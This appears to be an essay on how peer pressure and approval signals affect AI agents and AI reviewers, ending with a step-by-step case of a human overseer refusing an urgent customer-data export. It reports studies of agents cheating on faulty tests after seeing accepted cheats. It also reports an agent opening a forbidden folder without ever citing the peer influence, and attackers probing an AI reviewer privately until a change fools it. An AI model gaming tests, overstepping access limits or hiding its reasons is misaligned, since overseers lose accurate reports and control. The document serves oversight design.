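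*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that did the work instead of reviewing it. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated once the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

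| Model | What it learned about others | Failed or cheated without it | Failed or cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (Shehata and Li) | Two AI checkers agree on a wrong answer | 0% to 2% | 57% to 91% |
| gpt-5.6-luna (Vaid) | One teammate's cheat was accepted | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 (Vaid) | One teammate's cheat was accepted | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra (Vaid) | One teammate's cheat was accepted | 17% | 58% |

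Vaid's agents may have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass. But changing only the cheat's label also changed how many agents copied it, so approval itself had an effect. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. The warning did much less good once the record showed the cheat as accepted, which is a reason to hear objections before the first approval appears.

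*Peer pressure works on AI agents*, by Laurmaa (2026), a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes a test of one unnamed model working on a finance report. The agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions put off limits, and it could read messages from ten scripted teammates. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent opened it in 9% to 17% of runs instead of 33%. When they simply announced that they had changed their minds and opened it, the rate rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight. Across more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates as a reason. Other researchers can't repeat the test without knowing the model, but the result is a reason not to rely on an AI reviewer's own explanation of its verdict.

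An AI reviewer does have one great advantage over a human reviewer, because its owner can control everything it reads. The owner can give it the proposed change, the criteria and the test results without revealing who wants the change or who has approved it, whereas a human reviewer can't forget what her manager has told her. Hu and Qu note that separate contexts would block the kind of message they tested, though they did not test that design. The owner would also have to remove any such claims from the material itself, such as a code comment saying that a senior engineer has signed off.

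In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It had a clear rule to apply, and Vaid describes no attempt to sway it. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which the reviewer had rejected in nearly every case. Rejected work should therefore stay out of the shared record.

Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. An attacker can test changes in private until one fools the reviewer, then use it on every project that relies on that model. The reviewer and the agent may share more mistakes if they are versions of the same model, since AI judges sometimes favour work that resembles their own, according to research summarised in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).

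An AI reviewer is safest as an extra veto. It can stop an action, but a person still has to approve whatever it passes. Somebody must also be able to overrule its false alarms, and people who want an approval will pressure that person instead.

### One urgent request, step by step

At 4:20 on a Friday afternoon, an AI agent at a software company asks to copy the customer database to an outside supplier so the supplier can fix a billing fault. The head of operations writes to the overseer that invoices go out at six and that he will take responsibility. In the same thread, two colleagues say they have looked at the request and it is fine.

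She starts with the criteria. The company shares customer data only under a contract, and shares only the fields the recipient needs. There is a contract, but the request fails because the agent wants to send all 14 fields, including home addresses, and a billing repair should need about three. Before reading more of the thread, she records that she is refusing the request because it includes too many fields, and that she would reconsider a smaller export.

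Then she rings the head of operations on his directory number. He did send the message, and he is annoyed. He says two of her own colleagues have approved the export, so she tries to ring them too. One is on holiday and has written nothing all week. The other isn't in the directory. The head of operations is the request's only real supporter, and he had relied partly on those two false approvals.

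She pauses the agent, since pausing needs no waiting period, and tells the security team about the accounts. She doesn't have to work out whether the agent or an outsider created them. During the company's 30-minute wait, she asks the finance department what happens if the invoices are late, and learns that they can go out on Monday at little cost. The log now holds the manager's message, the two false comments and her calls, so any other reviewer who receives the request will see them.

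She asks a reviewer in another team for a second opinion, and sends him the request and the criteria without her verdict or the manager's name. He refuses it too, and points out that the supplier's server address doesn't match the one in the contract, which she had missed. She calls the head of operations back and tells him, in a sentence she has practised, that she can't approve this export but will look at a three-field version once security has cleared the accounts and the supplier has confirmed its address. If he still disagrees, he can ask for the company's formal override, with his reasons under his own name. He decides to wait until Monday.

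If the colleagues had been real, she would have asked each of them what they had checked. They might have tested that the export ran without looking at which fields it contained, in which case their approvals would not have been evidence about the addresses. If they had known that the repair needed all 14 fields, and the server address had been correct, she could have changed her verdict and recorded why, and the company would have lost about 40 minutes.
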